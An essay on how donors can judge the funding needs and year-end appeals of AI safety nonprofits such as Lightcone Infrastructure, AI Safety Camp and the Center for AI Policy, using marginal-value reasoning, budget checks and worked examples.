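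The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, shows why the ratings should be separate. In 2024 Mowshowitz had high confidence in it and rated its need as medium. A year later his confidence was still high but its need was "None Right Now," because private donors and the fund had given it enough for the medium term. The fund's simulation points the same way, since the project would have received only $20,000 of the next $5 million. (Mowshowitz was an evaluator in that round, so the two judgments aren't fully independent.)

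Mowshowitz's ratings of funding need don't show how quickly the value of each additional dollar falls. His top choice is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue, and he rates its need as "high." He puts its costs at about $3 million a year, partly covered by the venue, and thinks it could use more than ten times that amount well. Some of the larger sum would pay off a mortgage and buy neighboring buildings. A donor could want to keep the site running but not care about the buildings, and the rating doesn't separate the two. Mowshowitz also discloses close ties to Lightcone, so a donor might want a second opinion on how much good the additional money would do.

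His account also describes how the cut-off has moved between rounds. In 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could fund everything he thought worth funding. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (thezvi, 2024) describes "an embarrassment of riches" by 2024. Applications had more than doubled, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly every applicant wanted to grow. In 2025 there were still more good applications, and many groups were growing faster than the fund could support.

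In the worked example, an applicant can lose funding to new competitors even if its own plans haven't changed. If two labs, two policy groups and two training courses compete for the same $1.8 million, the money runs out at a score of 6 instead of 4. Each policy group gets $500,000, half as much as before, and the training courses get nothing. Doubling the budget would restore the old grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also brings in new evaluators for each round, so a rejection in 2025 is weak evidence that the same application would fail now.

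### Is it a mistake to think only about the margin?

Mowshowitz warns donors against considering only what one more dollar can do. He argues that this rewards organizations for putting their most valuable work at risk and penalizes those that keep spending low or protect their core work. In 2025 he added that a donor who insists on being the funder of last resort is failing to cooperate with other donors.

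Suppose two groups have $1 million each. Both have core work that costs $1 million and scores 10 points per dollar, and extra projects that cost $500,000 and score 4 points per dollar. The careful group pays for its core work and asks for $500,000 for the extra projects. The reckless group spends half its money on the extra projects and asks for $500,000 to save the rest of its core work. With another $500,000, either group would do all of its core work and the extra projects. But a donor who takes both requests literally will fund the reckless group, because the core work at risk is worth 5 million points and the extra projects only 2 million.

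The donor can avoid this trap and still judge her gift at the margin by asking what the group would do with its whole budget if she gave nothing. If the reckless group would cancel its extra projects when she refused, then her gift pays for those projects and is worth 2 million points, the same as at the careful group.

Mowshowitz's warning is stronger when the reckless group has already spent the money. Rescuing it at that point does 3 million points more good than funding the careful group. But if the rescue encourages another group to take the same gamble next year and nobody saves that one, the second group will have given up $500,000 of core work for extra projects, a loss of 3 million points. Rescues are worth it only if each one causes, on average, fewer than one such failure. A large funder that always rescues could easily cause more than that, but one donor with $20,000 probably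 won't unless many others follow the same rule.

Mowshowitz considers the margin too. He leaves out groups that he thinks would be a poor choice for marginal dollars, and he tells large donors to check the current need before giving. But he also says they shouldn't fear modest overfunding, since it frees staff from fundraising, and he wants donors to reward people for exceptional past work. Freeing staff from fundraising is a benefit of the next dollar, so it counts toward that dollar's value. A reward for past work may encourage good work by others, but it can be worth giving even to a group with no room for more funding, so a donor should decide on it separately.

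### Inflated budgets

An organization that describes a larger top level can get more money even if nobody believes it will reach that level. Suppose the lab in the example adds vague plans that persuade the evaluator to move the point where more money becomes useless from $1 million to $2 million. She still scores the first dollar at 10 and still assumes that value falls in a straight line. The lab's grant then rises from $600,000 to $982,000, while the policy group's falls to $727,000 and the course's to $91,000. If her original curve was right, the lab's last dollar scores about 0.2, when it could have scored more than 5 at either of the other organizations.

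The lab gains mostly in the middle of the curve, because stretching the line makes the dollars between $600,000 and $982,000 look much better than they are. It never reaches $1 million, so it gets nothing for the vague plans themselves. Discounting the top level therefore isn't enough. An evaluator has to either draw the curve for the firm plans first and add the ambitious ones separately, or bend the curve so that it drops where the firm plans end.

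The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, collected much of what an evaluator would need to compare the value of the first dollars with that of later ones. Applicants gave a base amount they were fairly confident they would use and could add an ambitious amount, with a one-page budget for each. They gave their confidence in each plan, in percentages where possible, and explained what would change if they got about half the base amount. They also reported the money they already had, their other applications and the chances of success, and funders who had turned them down or stopped supporting them.

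Applicants write those answers themselves, and in the 2026 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund required evaluators to skim every eligible application but not to evaluate each one fully. Mowshowitz tries to correct for optimism by rating a group's need as high only when he is confident that it can absorb more money after the fund's grant, though he notes that everyone seems eager to double their staff.

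A donor can also compare a group's past request with what it received and did. If the lab asked for $2 million last year, received $1 million and carried out the ambitious plans anyway, either another funder provided the rest or the plans didn't require the second million.

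## Can a year-end appeal be believed?

Comparing a group's past requests with what happened next is also the best way for donors to judge its December appeals. The few AI safety groups with a public record were mostly truthful about being short of money, but their headlines often suggested worse consequences than they would have faced without the last part of the sum they requested.

### Why appeals come in December

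American donors can deduct a gift from this year's taxable income only if they make it by December 31, and many don't know what they earned until the year is nearly over. Charities therefore make appeals at the end of the year, when donors are ready to give, and donors come to expect them. Giving Tuesday, a day set aside for donating, fell on December 1 this year. Funders who offer to match donations often set December 31 as the deadline.

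Much of the money arrives at the last moment. In its 2025 drive, MIRI received $514,853 from donors before December 25, 29% of what they would eventually give, and $1,287,584 on or after that date. Donors gave $582,427 on December 31 alone. Many gave in the final days to secure the full match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Even the January count was about a tenth too low, because mailed checks, employers' contributions and grants from donor-advised funds were still coming in.

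A progress bar therefore says little until the last week of the year. The group can make it more useful by telling donors how its previous drive went:

expected final total = total so far ÷ share that had arrived by the same date last year

Suppose an AI safety group wants to raise $400,000 by year-end and has raised $120,000 by December 24. If 30% of last year's donations had arrived by that date, the group is on course to raise the full $400,000. If 60% had arrived, it is on course to raise $200,000. The estimate is rough because one large gift can change the pattern, and a group running its first drive has no earlier drive to compare with.

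The progress bar is also less informative because donors react to it. Someone who wants to give only if others don't will wait until late December, and if many donors do this, the bar stays low even though they are willing to give plenty.

A donor can avoid guessing by paying into a donor-advised fund in December, which gives her that year's tax deduction, and choosing the recipient in January. If she had done this in 2025, she would have seen MIRI's fundraising result before choosing, and perhaps also the $2.9 million that another donor offered in January to complete the target. But she might miss a matching offer by waiting, and most of these funds can't support lobbying groups.

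### What a group gains by sounding short of money

The threat of closure can bring in donations. A donor who replied to Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 appeal described how he had settled on giving $1,000 the year before. At one step, he imagined waking up to the news that Lightcone's venue, and perhaps its website, had shut down for lack of money. He thought about how much he would regret not having given, and raised his planned donation to between $300 and $500. Later steps raised it to $1,000. He is only one donor, but his reaction would surprise few fundraisers.

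The main thing restraining a group is the loss of trust if someone finds out. Exaggerating pays when:

extra money raised now > chance of being caught × later donations lost

Suppose the invented group has a gap of $400,000 but announces $700,000, and the exaggeration brings in an extra $100,000. If getting caught would lose it $300,000 in later gifts, exaggerating pays as long as the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Published accounts raise that chance. The risk of losing later gifts is weakest as a deterrent for a group that really is about to close, because it has few later gifts to lose, though such a group also has less need to exaggerate.

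Sounding desperate can also harm a group. A good candidate may not want to join a group that says it could run out of money in May, and a customer may hesitate to book a venue that might be sold. A group that publishes such a warning anyway is either in real trouble or careless about its reputation.

### Statements that can be checked

A donor can test some of the claims in an appeal, but others would be equally true of a group whether it had two months of cash or two years.

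| Kind of statement | What a donor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Cash held on a given date | Ask for the current balance, and compare it with the tax return when that appears |
| The month the money runs out | Divide the cash by planned monthly spending |
| What the group would cut at each level of funding | See whether it made those cuts after falling short |
| What a given sum would buy | Count the hires or projects a year later |
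| "This is a critical moment" | Nothing |

Forethought said that on its baseline budget it would run out of money in mid-December 2026. That is days away, so a donor can ask how much is left and who is paying for the time after that. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026), an appeal from a nonprofit that works on AI and nuclear risk, calls the stakes "hard to overstate." The stakes may well be that high, but that has no bearing on how much money the institute needs.

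A group that writes a vague appeal may still have a real funding gap, since many good organizations write bad appeals. A donor can email them for the figures, and refusing to answer is a worse sign than vague language.

A warning that the group will close is harder to classify. It includes a consequence, but donors can test it only if the group misses its fundraising goal. Before then, they can ask whether the board has discussed closing, when staff would get notice, and what the group could sell or borrow against.

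### Lightcone's two drives

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, published detailed budgets two years in a row, so its appeals are unusually easy to test.

In November 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure announced that it needed $3 million to survive the next 12 months and had about $200,000 in the bank. After subtracting income from its venue, it expected to spend $1.9 million that year, plus $1 million of mortgage interest put off from the year before. The first million raised would probably last until May. The second would last until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of the year.

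Most of this is consistent. With $3 million, Lightcone would have had $3.2 million to cover $2.9 million of costs, leaving it $300,000. The first milestone looks slightly optimistic. Excluding interest, the budget was about $75,000 a month, so three months of spending plus the March interest payment would have used $1.225 million. Lightcone would have had only $1.2 million, though income from the venue may not have come in evenly.

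Donors had given just over $2.1 million when the drive closed in January 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, expected some difficulties, but wrote that Lightcone would probably have had to close or make very large cuts if it had raised less than $2 million. So the sum it needed to survive was closer to $2 million than to the $3 million in the appeal. The difference is about the value of a neighboring building that Lightcone owned outright and was trying to borrow against, which it disclosed in a footnote. A careful reader could have worked out that the third million was partly protection against being refused a loan.

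Lightcone never took out the loan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave it more money in mid-2025, and Lightcone paid the overdue interest. The table compares the budget in the 2024 appeal with what Lightcone reported near the end of 2025.

| | Forecast for 2025 | Reported for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Venue costs, including that year's interest | $2.6M | $3.6M |
| Venue income | $2.55M | $3.2M |
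| Venue shortfall | $0.05M | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.85M | $1.7M |
| Interest put off from 2024 | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Needed from donors | $2.9M | $3.1M |

Lightcone's total was within 7% of its forecast, closer than MIRI or GiveWell came in some years. The forecast for the venue was much less accurate, because costs were $1 million higher than expected and extra income covered only part of the difference. In 2024, the venue's upkeep also cost twice the forecast, but extra income covered the whole difference. Donors therefore have more reason to trust Lightcone's overall figure than its claim that the venue is about to break even.

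Lightcone's 2024 funding gap was real. It spent the money and hadn't been hiding a large balance. But it carried out its plans even though its fundraising drive fell almost $900,000 short, so an extra $50,000 that December would mostly have made a loan less likely or reduced what other funders needed to give later.

Lightcone's next appeal separated survival from growth more clearly. It was aiming for $3 million and needed about $2 million to continue as before. If it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling the venue. If it raised only $1.4 million, it would mortgage the neighboring building, which would cost about $70,000 in interest and $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income each year. The first $1.4 million would therefore keep Lightcone open, while much of the next $600,000 would let it avoid the mortgage and help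 pay for another project and one or two hires.

The donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, records $1,457,155 toward the $2 million. Donors could also give by other routes, so this is a minimum. It is already more than Lightcone said it needed to avoid closing, so the threat to close was never tested. Lightcone is still operating, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round of its new grant platform has finished.

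Both appeals also relied on the claim that large funders liked Lightcone's work but could no longer pay for it. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) supports part of this, listing $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on Lightcone's grants later confirmed that Good Ventures had left this area of work before his team decided whether to continue. He thought LessWrong had done a lot of good, but guessed that the value of extra money fell perhaps three to ten times as steeply there as at many other grantees. A donor who gave because the big funders approved of Lightcone should have considered both his praise and his guess about the value of extra money.

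### AI Safety Camp's warnings

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams to try AI safety research, works with much smaller sums. In January 2024 its organizers warned that the current camp might be the last. They had no savings left to live on and would not run a tenth edition without funding. According to AI Safety Camp, one donor had given €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000 through Manifund. If the camp didn't raise another $21,000, those five would get their money back. Even with the extra $21,000, the organizers thought they could run only a minimal version, helping teams get started and then leaving them to continue alone.

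The tenth edition went ahead. AI Safety Camp paid stipends only to people in low-income countries, so the shortage had a visible effect.

A year later, AI Safety Camp's organizers issued another warning. They had raised $6,000 and said that without at least $15,000 by February 1, there was a good chance they would take on other work, which would make the team hard to reassemble even if money came later. This time the drive passed its minimum and raised $45,115.

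That is only 15% of the $300,000 goal, and a donor looking at the progress bar might have thought the camp was finished. But Remmelt Ellen, in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, set out what each level would pay for:

| Raised | What the camp could do | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Support some teams, without a full program | 10 |
| $40,000 | Run the eleventh edition | 25 |
| $70,000 | Pay a third organizer | 35 |
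| $300,000 | Pay stipends | 40 |

By this list, the money raised was enough for a full edition. The first $40,000 paid for 25 projects at $1,600 each, while most of the last $230,000 would have gone to stipends. The camp's most urgent need was real but small, and most of the $300,000 goal was for other things.

Manifund's rule makes this kind of warning more believable. A group that can't keep the money if it misses its minimum has a reason to set that minimum as low as it can, and donors don't pay for a program that never happens. The camp's minimum fell from about $28,000 to $15,000 between the two drives, though the cheaper plan may also have offered less.

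Some people believed the warnings and still didn't give. One reader, who thought it reasonable to want to stop AI, wrote that he would have considered filling the gap himself if he hadn't lost faith in one organizer's judgment. He guessed that it would be slightly better if the camp ended. His main objection wasn't about the budget, so better accounts probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

### The group that closed

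The Center for AI Policy did run out of money, and it closed in 2025. It had spent two years trying to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. Its director had argued in a series of posts that the field funded far too much research relative to advocacy, and that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate.

A former staff member later published an account of the closure. The immediate reason was that the center could not raise enough money to continue. The writer at first blamed funders for opposing advocacy, but after talking to people who knew the funders, came to think the center's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early.

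The writer still thought that funders held advocacy to too high a standard, partly because many of them come from research. But as far as the writer knew, every funder that turned the center down had evaluated it at least briefly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once. The admission of mistakes is convincing because a former employee had little to gain by making it. The argument about funders' biases is harder to judge because the funders have not published their reasons.

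The closure proves that the center was short of money, but not that it had room for more funding. Funders may have been right to think its lobbying would achieve little, or they may have let a useful organization close. The center got changes into three draft bills, according to the same account, but nobody knows how valuable those changes were.

A small donor also needs to know whether the invented group has a realistic chance of raising the rest of the money. The group plans to spend $217,000 a month, so if it is going to close anyway, a gift of $20,000 keeps it open for less than three days. A pledge that takes effect only if others give enough is much safer than a gift.

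### If a group survives, was it exaggerating?

A donor may feel deceived if a group says it will close unless it reaches its fundraising target, then misses the target and stays open. Sometimes the donor is right, but the group's survival is weaker evidence of deception than it seems.

Suppose 100 groups each announce that they will close without a certain sum, then fail to raise it. Of these, 70 are honest and 30 are exaggerating. All 30 exaggerators survive, and so do 35 of the honest groups, by making cuts or finding a late donor. Knowing that a group survived therefore raises the probability that it was exaggerating from 30% to 46% (30 of 65). If late rescues are common and 80% of the honest groups survive, the probability rises only to 35%.

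Repeated survival is stronger evidence of exaggeration. Suppose the 65 survivors make the same threat the next year, miss their fundraising targets again and survive at the same rates as before. Then 30 of the 47 or 48 remaining groups, or 63%, are exaggerators.

This reasoning applies only to groups that raised less than they said they needed. Lightcone missed its headline target in 2024 but raised more than the amount below which it expected to close, and it passed that threshold again in 2025. AI Safety Camp passed its minimum in 2025. None of this suggests that either group was dishonest, though that would have been easier to see if Lightcone had put the closure threshold in the headline of its 2024 appeal.

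To judge whether a group exaggerated its funding gap, a donor can check whether it has made cuts. AI Safety Camp restricted its stipends, and Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million before its 2024 appeal. A group that misses its target but still hires everyone it had planned to needs to explain how it paid for them, for example by naming a late gift.

Late rescues are common in AI safety because a few donors can fill a gap of several million dollars on their own. After missing its target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but two donors made that unnecessary. Groups can't count on this, though. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI companies, so a fall in those companies' value could leave many groups without a rescuer in the same year.

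### Two appeals from this winter

On November 25, Vael Gates, who founded a group that organizes ordinary citizens, appealed on behalf of several such groups in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026). Gates argues that little time is left to slow down AI, that grassroots groups are badly underfunded, and that money would be useful within "weeks, not months." Moving money takes time, and turning it into campaigns takes more, so a donor who shares this view should not wait until spring.

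That is a reason to hurry, but it concerns AI more than any group's finances. It would apply equally to a group with a year's cash and no plans. Gates says that most of the groups wrote their own summaries and that nobody has independently verified them, so a donor should use the list to find groups to contact. She can ask each group how much cash it has, what it would do by the end of January with another $20,000, and what it would drop without the money. A group with a volunteer ready to become a paid organizer will easily be able to say how it would use the money.

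The second appeal comes from outside AI safety, but it shows how much detail a short letter can include. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) published a request from Balsa Research, a small group he helps run. Balsa wants to repeal the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between US ports. It usually raises about $100,000 a year and received $280,000 in 2025. It says $250,000 would keep it running much as it is and pay for an editor, while $650,000 would let it grow as fast as it realistically can.

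The letter also prices each addition. Two analysts would cost about $150,000 each, a part-time legislative drafter $80,000 and the editor $40,000. The larger plan adds everyone except the editor, who is already in the smaller one:

$250,000 + $150,000 + $150,000 + $80,000 = $630,000

That is within $20,000 of the request, so the larger figure is not a round number chosen for its size.

The timing is less certain. Balsa received the money to expand in late 2025, and its first full-time analyst started in May 2026. If the next two analysts also take about half a year to start, they will cost $150,000 over the next 12 months instead of $300,000, leaving Balsa with about $150,000. Balsa also says that now is an unusually important time, because the government has suspended part of the law until February 2027. Unlike most such claims, this one has a date that anyone can look up. But people hired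 with this month's donations will probably start after February. Unless the government extends the suspension, the deadline is a better argument for paying the editor to publish existing research than for hiring analysts.

A donor would still want to know Balsa's current balance and whether it has asked any foundation for the money, and she could ask about both in one email.

### Does public fundraising help other donors?

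The main argument for public fundraising is that it makes groups publish information they would otherwise show only to foundations. After Lightcone posted its budget, anyone, including people who never intended to give, could compare it with the following year's results. If a group raises all its money privately, outsiders may have only an old tax return to examine.

Strangers can also ask questions about a public appeal. In the comments on Lightcone's 2025 post, a reader asked what had happened to its plan from the year before to build a research institute, and Habryka said he was still thinking about it but no longer liked the original idea. Another asked whether rich Anthropic employees would soon cover Lightcone's costs. Habryka replied that he would not want more than about 40% of Lightcone's money to come from AI companies or their current employees, which helps other donors judge how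 much of the gap such gifts could fill. He also estimated that a $100,000 booking for a large event was worth about as much to Lightcone as a $70,000 donation, so a reader planning a conference could help without donating.

The replies also included criticism. Someone who had given $100,000 the year before explained why he wasn't giving again, which foundations rarely do so openly when they stop a grant. He valued LessWrong but was unenthusiastic about many of Lightcone's other projects, and he no longer trusted his feeling that he ought to save the venue because the world would be foolish to lose it.

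The argument against trusting public appeals is that public fundraising rewards groups for writing well and having an audience. Lightcone's 2025 appeal was almost 15,000 words long, and Lightcone owns the website where many of its likely donors spend their time. In 2024 it planned to show its fundraising progress on the site's front page. *Open Thread 413*, on Scott Alexander's popular blog Astral Codex Ten, also sent readers to the 2025 drive. A group that briefs officials in private has no such audience and can't publicly describe its best work. Many of Lightcone's donors also gave partly out of gratitude for a site they used, which is a good reason to give but poor evidence of what another dollar would do.

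Writing appeals also takes time. One regular donor told Lightcone that they didn't need nearly so much detail to keep giving. If a senior employee spends three weeks on an appeal that raises $50,000, the organization may have gained more from that person's regular work.

Donors have fewer shortcuts this winter because Mowshowitz didn't have time to update his annual list of nonprofits. Public appeals are still useful, since the figures help everyone and a donor can ignore the rest. She can start with the budget and last year's results, and read the case for the group's importance only if those are sound. A group that can't publish much could give donors most of the benefit of a full appeal with a one-page statement of its cash, planned spending and expected income, which would take an afternoon to write.
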